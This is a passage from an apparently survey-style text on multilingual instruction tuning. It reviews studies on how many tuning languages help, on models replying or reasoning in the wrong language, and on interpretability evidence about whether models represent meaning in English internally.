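The experiments above used at most 12 languages. Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM 52 times, adding one language each time. They used parallel data with about 65,000 examples per language. English came first, then Chinese, then the rest in alphabetical order. Their three tests required the model to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, choose a story's ending, and work out what a pronoun refers to.

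On the first two tests, average accuracy kept rising well after the tuning data included a handful of languages, though the gains shrank. On the pronoun test, it fluctuated with no strong trend. Adding other languages did little for accuracy in English and Chinese, and on the pronoun test both did best after tuning on English alone.

Accuracy often rose most when the test language itself was added to the tuning data. Accuracy in Estonian, Italian and Thai rose as soon as the tuning data included them, although BLOOM's developers had not deliberately included any of the three in pretraining. Turkish was an exception, as its accuracy rose before Turkish was added and barely changed afterwards. Haitian Creole and Basque were in BLOOM's pretraining data but never in the tuning data. Tuning improved accuracy in both, but going from a few tuning languages to 52 brought no significant further gain.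 Accuracy in Quechua, which was in neither the pretraining nor the tuning data, stayed close to the base model's.

So the rising average is consistent with the plateau that Shaham and colleagues found in languages left out of tuning. Performance in the languages that Ji and Chen left out also stopped improving early, and the average kept rising partly because more of the tested languages were added to the tuning data.

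The exact shape of these curves is unreliable for several reasons. Ji and Chen added the languages in one fixed order, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of languages from the effect of which ones were included. They also ran each mixture only once. The first mixture to include Korean did much worse on all three tests than the mixtures with slightly fewer or more languages, although its training looked normal. Finally, models with more languages trained for more steps. Ji and Chen limited this difference by processing more examples per step, but their settings imply about 770 steps for the one-language model and about 8,000 for the 52-language model.

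They also tested whether similarity between languages predicts accuracy better than the number of languages does. For each mixture, they added up the similarity of every tuning language to the test language. Similarity based on shared ancestry was often the best predictor. On the story test in Swahili, for example, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.56 for the number of languages. But the sum, as they define it, includes the test language itself once that language is in the mixture. For a language with few relatives in the list, like Swahili, a high correlation may mostly reflect the jump in accuracy when the language itself was added.

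### Larger models and different tasks

Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, used augmentation to compare tasks and model sizes. They fixed the English data at 10,000 examples per task and added up to 5,000 examples each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. The three tasks were open-ended requests, news summaries and grade-school math. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Aya 23, a multilingual family from Cohere. They tested each model in the five tuning languages and in three others, Arabic, Korean and Portuguese.

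The table gives averages over all eight languages for two of the tasks. A judge model rated the open-ended replies from 1 to 5, and replies in the wrong language got a 1.

| Task and base model | English only | 100 examples per added language | 400 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (1–5), Aya 7B | 3.64 | 3.68 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Open-ended requests (1–5), Llama 3.1 8B | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.69 | 2.95 |
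| Open-ended requests (1–5), Aya 35B | 4.26 | 4.32 | 4.31 | 4.29 |
| Math (% correct), Aya 7B | 25 | 32 | 37 | 41 |
| Math (% correct), Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Math (% correct), Aya 35B | 62 | 64 | 66 | 64 |

Aya 7B stopped improving on open-ended requests at about 400 examples per language, but was still improving on math at 5,000. Aya 35B gained little on either task because it was already good after English-only tuning. Llama 3.1, which Shimabucoro and colleagues suspect saw less multilingual text in pretraining, started lowest and gained the most. Summarization performance changed little for any of the models.

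Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Llama 3.1's rating for open-ended requests was 2.96 with 200 examples per language, 2.69 with 400 and 3.01 with 800. In math, Aya 35B's accuracy in Spanish fell from 67% to 44% between 2,000 and 5,000 examples per language, although Spanish was one of the added languages.

The left-out languages improved too, but their gains may have levelled off sooner as examples were added. In math, Aya 7B's average accuracy in the four added languages rose from 23% to 38% with 400 examples per language and to 46% with 5,000. In the left-out languages, Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, it rose from 20% to 29% and then stayed there. A sudden drop in Korean pulled down the last figure, so the plateau may be partly noise. For the 35B model, Shimabucoro and colleagues found only a small gap between added and left-out languages in math and open-ended requests.

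The choice of languages also mattered. The researchers tuned Aya 7B on either English, Spanish and French or English, Japanese and Chinese. On open-ended requests and summaries, it improved about equally with either mixture in languages that use the Latin alphabet, but in languages with other scripts it needed the Japanese and Chinese data to improve much. In math, the Spanish and French mixture had a slightly higher peak average outside English (37.4%, compared with 36.6%), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

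Shimabucoro and colleagues also tuned the models on all three tasks at once, which is closer to how developers build an assistant. With 5,000 English examples per task instead of 10,000, Aya 7B's average math accuracy fluctuated between 12% and 34% as they added data in other languages, and never reached the 41% it had when tuned on math alone. Aya 35B peaked at 69%, compared with 66% when tuned on math alone. They conclude that how much another language helps depends on the task, the model's size and the rest of the tuning data.

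### Adding one language in math and API calling

Dhaliwal and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments in 2026, with newer base models. They made 22 mixtures of up to ten languages and tuned five Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on each, once for math and once for API calling, for a total of 220 runs. Like Shimabucoro and colleagues, they used augmentation, but every language contributed the same number of examples. The data were parallel, so adding a language introduced no new math problems or API requests.

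The simplest comparison is between tuning on English alone and tuning on English plus one of Spanish, Japanese, Bengali or Swahili. The table shows the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, and how often the two-language model did better.

| Language tested | API calling | Math | Two languages better than English alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 | 87.5% of comparisons |
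| Another non-English language | +3.4 | +1.6 | 74.4% |
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 | 75.0% |

Adding a second language such as Bengali to the tuning data usually helped most in that language, but it also tended to help in others, including Swahili and even English. The gains in other languages were modest, and in about a quarter of comparisons adding the second language didn't help.

The middle row includes Telugu, a southern Indian language that Dhaliwal and colleagues kept out of every mixture to test transfer to a new language. The margin of error they report for that row implies 160 comparisons, a total that is only possible if 40 of them are in Telugu. The two-language models won 119 of the 160. This pooled figure supports transfer to left-out languages in general, but it doesn't show whether Telugu gained as much as Spanish or Japanese.

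The margins of error also understate the uncertainty in the win rates. Each combination of model and task had only one English-only run (ten in all), which served as the baseline for four two-language models in several test languages. A single English-only run that happened to score poorly would therefore give the two-language models many wins at once.

Adding more languages kept improving performance in low-resource languages, while performance in high-resource languages leveled off without getting worse. The one clear exception was the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), whose API calling performance peaked at four or five languages and then declined slightly, perhaps because it has too little capacity for more.

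Dhaliwal and colleagues also asked whether tuning on enough other languages can replace data in the test language. For their two largest models, they compared tuning on English plus the test language with tuning on four, six or nine languages that didn't include it. For Spanish and Japanese, the six- and nine-language mixtures were never significantly worse. For Bengali and Swahili, the nine-language mixture performed comparably to English plus the test language in only 62.5% of cases. Each of these results seems to rest on about eight cases, and a difference too small to be statistically significant could still matter in practice.

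Models tuned on six or nine languages other than English did at least as well in English as models tuned on English plus one other language. The API-calling mixtures still contained some English, though, because every translation kept the API and parameter names in English.

Dhaliwal and colleagues fitted a regression to all the runs to predict accuracy from the model, the task and the tuning mixture. Including the test language in the mixture raised predicted accuracy by 8.9 points. The number of languages had a smaller effect, with diminishing returns. Going from one tuning language to ten raised predicted accuracy on a given test language by about 3.6 points, not counting the gain from including that language.

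### Are the gains just due to more training?

In these experiments, a model tuned on two languages had twice as many examples as one tuned on English alone. Each model was trained for up to six passes through its data, in steps of 512 examples. For API calling, six passes is about 35 steps for English alone, 71 for two languages and 354 for ten. For math, it is about 117, 234 and 1,172. Thirty-five steps is very few, so the English-only model may not have finished learning the task. The regression can't rule this out, because the number of examples rises in exact proportion to the number of languages.

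For each model, Dhaliwal and colleagues used the checkpoint (a saved copy from some point during training) with the best accuracy on separate validation examples. This protects against training for too long but not against stopping too early. It may also favor the two-language models, because the researchers chose English-only checkpoints by English accuracy and two-language checkpoints by average accuracy in both languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiments showed that a model can score well in English and still have problems in other languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare mixtures at a fixed training budget and leave this for future work.

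Other experiments make it unlikely that longer training explains all of the gains. Shaham and colleagues and Kew and colleagues kept the amount of data constant and still saw gains in languages left out of the tuning data, although they tested chat rather than math. For math, Shimabucoro and colleagues' study is more directly relevant because it drew its training and test problems from the same collections as Dhaliwal and colleagues. Adding 100 examples in each of four languages increased the tuning set by only 4%, from 10,000 to 10,400 examples, but raised Llama 3.1's average accuracy from 19% to 40%. In Portuguese, which was not among the four, accuracy rose from 20% to 54%. Slightly longer training alone could hardly have produced gains that large.

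The objection is stronger against the claim that adding a second language improves a model's English. When the total amount of tuning data was fixed, English scores stayed the same in Kew's experiments and fell in Shaham's. The 3.4-point gain in English math could easily come from training on twice as many worked solutions, even if half of them were in Bengali. So there is fairly good evidence that adding other languages helps non-English users, but only weak evidence that it helps English users.

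### How a pinch can be enough while more still helps

A few hundred examples per added language can bring most of the gain, though more examples can still help. Aya 7B's math accuracy rose by 12 points with the first 400 examples per added language and by 4 more with the next 4,600.

Whether researchers notice that second, smaller gain depends partly on the task. An improvement of two or three points in math accuracy can show up when many runs are pooled, but the same improvement could disappear in a judge model's ratings of open-ended replies. Math may also need more data. A few examples can be enough if a chat model mainly has to learn to answer in the user's language, but solving word problems in Japanese also requires understanding each problem and getting every step right.

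The benefit also depends on the model being tuned. Adding the same four languages helped Llama 3.1 far more than Aya 35B, which had little left to gain after English-only tuning. Small models and models with little multilingual pretraining have more to gain, although a very small model may also run out of capacity, as Dhaliwal's 0.6-billion-parameter model shows.

The data budget explains some of the remaining difference. When the total number of examples is fixed, each new language takes examples away from the others, so the gains should level off sooner than when the developer adds examples without removing any. The plateaus were also clearest in languages missing from the tuning data, while gains continued largely when researchers tested the languages they had added.

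For a chat assistant built on a large multilingual model, these results suggest that a few hundred examples in each of several varied languages would give most of the benefit. They don't show that this is enough for a small model, for math, or for a low-resource language that the developer particularly wants to support. Most of the evidence also comes from translated data, which can't show what examples written by native speakers about local matters would add.

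*Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, rather than example answers, to train models to answer questions from documents retrieved by a search. In this setting, too, performance fell as the number of training languages decreased.

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, developers also have to decide which kind of non-English data to pay for, because worked reasoning in many languages costs much more than ordinary instruction-answer pairs. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes a mixture of plentiful English reasoning, some reasoning in other languages, and ordinary multilingual pairs with the reasoning left blank. The ordinary pairs are meant to teach the model to match the user's language, including when it reasons.

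## In which language does the model reply and reason?

A chat model can understand a German request, work out a good answer, and then write it in English. Kew and colleagues give an example from a reading test. The model received a German passage about American football and a German question asking how many of a player's interceptions led to touchdowns. It answered "two", which was correct but was marked wrong because the expected answer was "zwei", the word used in the passage. The task instructions were in English, which may have encouraged the English answer, but models also do this when the whole prompt is in German.

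A test has to score the language of a reply separately from its helpfulness. Chen and colleagues did this by computing each model's score twice, once with the judge model's original grades and once with every wrong-language reply graded zero. If a model's score in Bulgarian falls from 110 of 150 points to 40 after this correction, the judge model gave the other 70 points to replies that many Bulgarian users couldn't read. Models tuned only on English lost far more points from the correction than models tuned in any other way.

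### The dispute over English replies

Studies differ on how often models tuned only on English reply in English to prompts in other languages. Kew and Chen both found that they often do. Shaham and colleagues found almost no such replies with PaLM 2, and Chirkova and Nikoulina found few with Llama 2 after choosing the learning rate carefully.

Kew and colleagues used a language identifier to check whether Llama 2 replied in the user's language when prompted in German, Bulgarian and Icelandic. After English-only tuning it often didn't, but after tuning on nearly 10,000 conversations in more than 30 languages it almost always did. This was true even in Icelandic, where most of what it wrote was nonsense, so a model can learn which language to reply in without being able to write it usefully.

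Kew's scoring rule, which gives any wrong-language reply the lowest helpfulness grade, can't explain the disagreement, because the identifier counted the English replies directly.

LoRA isn't a good explanation either. It made no difference to how often Chirkova and Nikoulina's Llama 2 replied in the right language, and Chen's English-only models were the least consistent whether they were tuned with LoRA or in full.

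The size of the tuning set matters more. Chirkova and Nikoulina's model replied in the wrong language much more often after tuning on 1,000 English examples than on 15,000. But Chen and colleagues tuned on 52,000 and still got many English replies, so a large English set doesn't prevent the problem by itself.

Too high a learning rate also produced English replies in their experiments, but Kew used a low one. Kew trained on the same conversations many times, which may have had a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

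The remaining explanation is multilingual pretraining, which Shaham and colleagues favor. TowerBase, the version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, replied in the right language somewhat more often than the original. However, Chen's models included the multilingual BLOOM, and its replies were still less consistent after English-only tuning than after multilingual tuning. The studies also tested different languages, and the choice of language matters a great deal.

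### A benchmark for language confusion

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, introduced the term "language confusion" for replies in a language the user didn't want. They distinguish three levels: a model may write the whole reply in the wrong language, switch for some lines, or insert single words. Their example of the last is "a jarring user 经验", which uses the Chinese word for experience.

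Their benchmark covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of the prompts, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in that language. Another 4,500 are in English and ask for a reply in a different language, as in "Respond in French". They removed prompts that a model could answer with a single word, a list or program code, because language identifiers do badly on such text.

A reply passes the line-level test only if every line is in the right language, so a reply entirely in English also fails. The word-level test covers only replies that pass the line-level test. In languages such as Arabic and Japanese, it checks for English dictionary words. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it checks for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a French reply.

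Suppose 80 of 100 Japanese replies pass the line-level test and 8 of those 80 contain a stray English word. The line-level pass rate is 80% and the word-level pass rate is 72/80, or 90%. Marchisio and colleagues combine the two with a harmonic mean, 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9), which is about 85%, higher than the 72% of replies that are entirely clean.

The table shows line-level pass rates, in percent, for some of the models. Every column except the last is for replies in the language of the prompt.

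| Model | All 15 languages | Spanish | German | Hindi | Korean | Reply in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 95.7 | 59.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 98.3 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 19.0 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.1 |
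| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 92.4 |

The Llama versions tested are Meta's finished chat models. When Llama 2 and Llama 3 replied in the wrong language, it was usually English. Llama 3.1 almost never answered in English when the user wrote in another language, but it still had trouble when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. Marchisio and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes Command R, but OpenAI's models did about as well as Command R in the same-language test. The rates of correct-language replies may be slightly too high for every model, because replies stopped at 100 tokens and the test missed any switch to another language after that.

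These results help explain why Chirkova and Nikoulina saw so few English replies. They tested French, Portuguese and Russian, in which even Llama 2's chat version passed 88% to 91% of the time. It passed 1% of the time or less in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, so testing Korean might have revealed a much bigger problem. Chen's English-tuned models showed a similar split between languages, although they did badly in Russian.

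The amount of pretraining text in a language only roughly predicts how well a model does in it. German had the largest non-English share of Llama 2's pretraining data, yet Llama 2 passed only 59% of the time in German. The choice of prompts may partly explain this, because the German prompts all came from one source, while those in Spanish and French came from three.

The benchmark also shows that English-centric pretraining isn't enough to cause English replies. On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the Llama 2 70B base model passed 98.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% after Meta's tuning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tuned model, because a base model may stay in Korean by continuing the user's text without answering. But the base model rarely switched to English, so English-centric pretraining is unlikely to be the whole cause.

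Marchisio and colleagues tested how tuning affects the base version of Command R, a multilingual model. Its pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8% after instruction tuning on English alone, and to 74.3% after English preference tuning. When 10% of the instruction data was in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%.

The most likely explanation for the dispute is that English-only tuning biases every model toward English, but this changes the reply language only when the base model is weak in the user's language or the training is too heavy. PaLM 2 had enough multilingual pretraining to keep replying in the user's language for every language tested. With careful tuning, Llama 2 could do the same in French but probably not in Korean. No experiment has varied pretraining, learning rate, repetition and test language together, so this explanation remains an inference from studies with quite different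 setups.

### Remedies besides multilingual tuning

Developers can also reduce confusion without retraining. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random from the most likely candidates. Marchisio and colleagues examined Command R's replies to 15 Chinese prompts and found nine switches into English in five replies. The software was choosing among an average of 3.6 candidates at those points and 1.6 elsewhere. In one case, it picked the English word "called", which was the third most likely candidate and had a 22% chance of selection.

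Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, makes stray English words rarer. At a temperature of 1, 74.5% of Command R's Japanese replies were free of them, compared with 96.9% when it always took the most likely token. Lowering the temperature doesn't help when English is the model's most likely output. Beam search, which compares several possible continuations before choosing one, slightly reduced stray words. But when the user asked in English for a reply in another language, it lowered the line-level pass rate from 74.1% to as little as 68.4%.

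Five sample questions and answers in the prompt, none in the test language, raised the pass rate of Command R's base version from 86.2% to 99.0% in the same-language test. For the finished Command R, a single example lowered the pass rate from 98.6% to 68.3% in that test but raised it from 68.1% to 82.9% when the prompt asked for a reply in another language.

Even the best models had trouble with requests for another language when the task was complex. GPT-4o passed about 97.5% of the time on simpler prompts of this kind, but 82.1% on complex ones. Longer prompts weren't consistently harder, so complexity seems to matter more than length. Command R followed a separate instruction, such as "Reply in Turkish", about 85% of the time, but only 69% when the task itself mentioned the language, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

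Multilingual tuning didn't improve these results. Command R's base version passed 78.3% of the time after English instruction tuning and 78.2% after multilingual instruction tuning. Since the prompts are in English, the model mainly needs to follow English instructions well. Multilingual tuning didn't remove stray words either. The word-level pass rate was 98.7% for the base model, 95.5% after multilingual instruction tuning and 93.4% after multilingual preference tuning.

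### The token where a reply switches language

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied confusion points, the places where the first token of an unwanted language appears. On the same-language prompts from Marchisio's benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 passed the line-level test 36.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% for a version tuned on many languages.

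One experiment replaced the first wrong token whenever Llama 3 switched language, using the token the multilingual version would have written, and then let Llama 3 continue. The pass rate rose to 68.9%, so changing a single token fixed about half of the failed replies. In Vietnamese, the rate rose from 11% to 62%.

Most of the failures probably began at the start of the reply. Only 39.9% of lines were in the right language, barely more than the share of replies that passed, so the failed replies must have contained few correct lines. In effect, the replacement often gave Llama 3 a first word in the user's language, after which it was much more likely to continue in that language.

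To see what happened before a switch, Nie and colleagues used a tool that reads a provisional guess at the next token from each layer of the model. The guesses in the early and middle layers were mostly English, even when the reply came out in the right language. In the last few layers, tokens in the user's language overtook English in successful replies, while English stayed ahead in failed ones. This suggests that tuning only the last layers might correct the reply language.

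Nie and colleagues tried a smaller intervention. They looked for neurons (individual units in the network) that contributed much more to the unwanted token in Llama 3 than in the multilingual version. Switching off 100 of them raised the average share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78% across 14 non-English languages. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI, the test of whether one sentence follows from another, and barely changed on sentiment classification.

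The edited model came within 5 points of the multilingual version in only three of the 14 languages (Portuguese, Chinese and Italian), so the figures don't support Nie and colleagues' description of the two as comparable in most languages. In Korean, 40% of the edited model's lines were in the right language, compared with 100% for the multilingual version. Finding the neurons also requires a multilingual version of the model, which a developer could use instead. The experiment is more valuable as evidence that the choice of reply language depends partly on a small number of components.

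### Reasoning in English whatever the prompt

Most recent models reply in the user's language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* cites a 2025 test in 18 languages in which general-purpose models did so over 95% of the time. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did so substantially less often. They did worst on the steps themselves, which they often wrote in English even when the question and answer were both in another language.

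Models may reason in English when prompted in other languages because of their tuning data. Most public collections of worked reasoning are in English. One collection from Nvidia has prompts and answers in five other languages but keeps the reasoning in English, which teaches a model to do the same.

Asking the model to reason in the prompt's language isn't very effective. Researchers at Cohere tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model, by adding "Think in the same language as the prompt" to each request. On non-English common-sense questions, the share of reasoning in the prompt's language rose only from 7.9% to 12.2%. On advanced math, it stayed at 0.2%.

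The researchers then started the model's reasoning with a short phrase in the user's language, and the shares rose to 94.7% and 87.6%. As in the Llama 3 experiment, the first few words had a large effect on the language of what followed. But accuracy on advanced math fell from 39.8% to 27.6%, and scores on open-ended requests dropped by 12 points. Some of the model's reasoning repeated itself until it ran out of space.

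### Training a model to reason in the user's language

Training a model to reason in a particular language works better than forcing it to. The Cohere team took Tiny Aya, a multilingual base model with 3.35 billion parameters, and tuned it on three kinds of data. These were roughly 2 million examples of English reasoning, a much smaller set of machine-translated reasoning in 44 other languages (under 5,000 examples for most of them), and 4.9 million ordinary instruction pairs in 67 languages. They also tuned a second copy on the same data with all the reasoning in English.

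The table compares the two models in languages other than English. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for open-ended requests, where a judge model's ratings are rescaled to 0–100.

| Test | Reasons in prompt's language, English reasoner | Reasons in prompt's language, multilingual reasoner | Score, English reasoner | Score, multilingual reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | 10.5% | 95.2% | 85.3 | 85.8 |
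| Requests with set conditions | 7.9% | 96.8% | 52.8 | 50.7 |
| Everyday common sense | 28.4% | 98.3% | 72.3 | 70.7 |
| Cultural questions | 15.2% | 93.8% | 42.6 | 39.8 |
| Advanced math | 0.1% | 94.9% | 18.6 | 11.1 |

On a sixth test, grade-school math, the multilingual reasoner used the prompt's language 96.5% of the time. The rate was therefore above 93% on all six tests, which together covered 60 languages. Some of these, such as Spanish and Portuguese, had no worked reasoning in the tuning data. Reasoning in the user's language lowered the score by at most about 3 points on five of the tests and by 7.5 points on the other, advanced math.

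Every prompt in the team's overall comparison of models included a request to reason in the user's language, so these rates might be lower without one. A language identifier also counted reasoning as correct if most of it was in the right language, which is more lenient than Marchisio's requirement that every line be in the right language. Larger 2026 models trained to reason in the user's language, such as Cohere's Command A+, didn't achieve perfect rates either.

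The team varied the training mixture to see which data affected how often the model reasoned in the prompt's language. When trained on English reasoning alone, it did so 12.8% of the time. Adding the translated reasoning raised this to 86.1%, and adding the ordinary pairs raised it further.

To test the effect of the number of training languages, they trained models on reasoning in English plus one, two or ten other languages. For languages without reasoning examples, the share of grade-school math reasoning in the prompt's language rose from 14% to 35% and then 60%. The gain was smaller for requests with set conditions, from 10% to 16%. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, and adding languages didn't make the model worse in those it had already learned. Training on reasoning in some languages thus makes the model more likely to reason in the prompt's language in others, much as it does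 with replies.

The ordinary pairs had a surprisingly large effect for data that contains no reasoning. The team kept translated reasoning at 10% of the data and replaced some of the English reasoning with ordinary pairs. Going from none to 10% ordinary pairs raised the share of grade-school math reasoning in the prompt's language from 46% to 89%, again in languages without reasoning examples. Accuracy in those languages rose from 49% to 67%. The best share of ordinary pairs was 20% to 30%. At around 40%, the model increasingly skipped the reasoning and answered directly, like the replies in the ordinary pairs. The experiment shows that a model can learn to match the user's language from ordinary replies and apply this to its reasoning. It doesn't show transfer to languages missing from the tuning data, because the ordinary pairs include the languages in question.

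Adding more English reasoning data improved accuracy on the math tests but did almost nothing for open-ended requests. A model trained to reason first in English and then in other languages reasoned in those languages reliably, but it lost accuracy and sometimes mixed languages. Averaging the weights of several models, each trained to reason in different languages, produced a model that was accurate but went back to reasoning in English. Mixing all the data from the start gave the best compromise.

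### What users lose and gain when a model reasons in English

A user who can't read English can't check English reasoning. If a model misreads a medical question in Swahili, its English reasoning may show where it went wrong, but a nurse who reads only Swahili couldn't find the error. The model may also lose part of the meaning when it restates the question in English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* cites earlier studies that found both such losses and better results on cultural questions when models reasoned in the user's language.

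In the team's own comparison, however, the English reasoner scored slightly higher on the two tests of local knowledge (everyday common sense and cultural questions). This may be partly because the non-English reasoning used in training was translated from English and probably kept English ways of framing a problem. Training on reasoning written by native speakers might give different results. For now, the stronger argument for reasoning in the user's language is that the user can read it.

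English reasoning benefits users mainly by improving accuracy on hard problems. The English reasoner solved 18.6% of the advanced math problems in languages other than English, compared with 11.1% for the multilingual one. Reinforcement learning, which the team didn't use, might narrow the gap. But *Building Multilingual Bridges* also cites evidence that reinforcement learning for correct answers makes a model's reasoning drift toward English, especially in low-resource languages, and that rewarding the model for staying in the user's language lowers accuracy somewhat. Developers who reward only correct answers are therefore likely to get English reasoning, whether or not they intend to.

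## What happens inside the model when a skill learned in English is used in another language?

The leading explanation of cross-lingual transfer is that a model handles a request in three stages. Early layers turn the text into a representation of its meaning that is largely the same in every language. Middle layers use this representation to work out a response, and late layers express it in the target language. If so, English tuning could improve the middle stage for all languages. There is good evidence that models share representations across languages. The evidence that the shared representation is a form of English is weaker, and few experiments have tested whether English tuning works by changing the middle stage.

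### Why a shared middle stage would produce transfer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its state. Every layer adds an adjustment to the state, based on that token and the ones before it, and the model predicts the next token from the state after the last layer. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state. Its developers didn't assign a task to any layer, so any division into stages must have developed during training.

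On the three-stage account, the early layers turn the English and Portuguese versions of the earlier question about keeping a dog hydrated into nearly the same state, apart from some record of the language. In the base model, the middle layers turn that state into another question of the same sort. English tuning changes the middle layers so that the state leads to advice about water bowls instead. Because the Portuguese question produces nearly the same state, it now leads to the same advice without any Portuguese tuning examples, and the late layers put that advice into Portuguese as they always did.

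The argument fails if E doesn't bring the input language, here Portuguese, to the shared state. This failure is most likely for languages with little pretraining text. The argument also fails if tuning damages D, which may be what happened when Chirkova and Nikoulina's model switched to English after tuning at a high learning rate.

### Reading words off the middle layers

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, the tool that Nie and colleagues used to study where replies switch language. To predict a token, a model multiplies its final state by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. States have the same length in every layer, so researchers can take a middle layer's state h, compute softmax(Wh), and see which token the model would predict if it stopped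 there.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" with the translation missing. The last layer gave the correct Chinese word, 花. Several middle layers gave the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

The pattern held across hundreds of prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the lens showed nothing recognizable in the first 40 layers, where the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. English versions of the answer dominated from layers 41 to 70, and Chinese versions from layer 71 on. The results were similar when the model had to fill a gap in a sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese appeared as early as English.

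Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. They reject the simpler explanation that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. They measured how closely each state lined up with the rows of W, relative to how closely the rows line up with one another. This measure stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of the information in a middle state lies in directions that the lens can't detect.

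The lens would also show English words if the model's internal state were language-neutral. Softmax divides all the probability among actual tokens, and no token represents the concept of a flower independently of language. A language-neutral state will therefore show up as the nearest word, which is probably English in a model whose pretraining text was 90% English.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences rather than single words. They had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, "eau" and "lac" first appeared as "water" and "lake". In Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71% for Gemma 2, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya 23, the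 most multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs passed through English most often, while articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23.

Schut and colleagues also tried to influence what the models wrote by adding steering vectors to their internal states during writing. A steering vector is the difference between a model's states for two contrasting texts, such as one about love and one about hate, and adding it pushes the output toward the first topic. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. Vectors computed from English text generally worked best. Even for sentences in French or German, they did better than vectors computed from text in those languages.

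Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose their main words in a space centered on English. The result also shows that English and French share much of their representation, since an English vector couldn't steer French writing if the model represented the two languages separately. English might have the advantage only because the model has seen far more English text and learned more precise representations from it. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the one that the model selects words in English.

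### Is English the model's inner language?

If English words appear in the middle layers because of the pretraining data, pretraining on a different mix of languages should produce different words there. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two models developed for Japanese in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024). Swallow is Llama 2 with further pretraining on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was pretrained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

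When the answer was in Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers produced English words, Swallow's produced both English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's produced mostly Japanese. LLM-jp's middle layers also favored Japanese when it answered in Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, but favored English when it answered in French. The language that appears in the middle layers thus depends on both the pretraining data and the target language.

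A small set of examples suggests that the intermediate language also affects the content of an answer. Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, along with a few other questions whose answers differ between cultures. The middle layers tended to begin with an answer from the culture of the intermediate language, and later layers moved toward the correct one.

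Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, raise a more basic objection, which is that the answer depends on the tool. They examined the same states in up to 12 models with three methods:

- the ordinary logit lens
- the tuned lens, which first adjusts a middle state to resemble a final one, using a correction learned separately for each layer
- a geometric probe, which learns where each language's states typically lie in a layer and then estimates which language a new state most resembles

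The methods often disagreed. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens showed much more English than the geometric probe did. The gap was especially large for Llama 3.1 between the middle of the network and three-quarters of the way through, where the logit lens still showed a lot of English but the geometric probe already pointed to the language of the question. The tuned lens also pointed to the question's language, but its training to predict the final output makes this result likely, which is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it.

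Not all of the English is an artifact of the logit lens, since the geometric probe also found a temporary shift toward English in Aya 23 and some movement toward it in Llama 2. In Apertus, a more multilingual model, the shifts were almost entirely toward other languages. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's inner language directly. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and didn't alter any internal states to see how the output changed.

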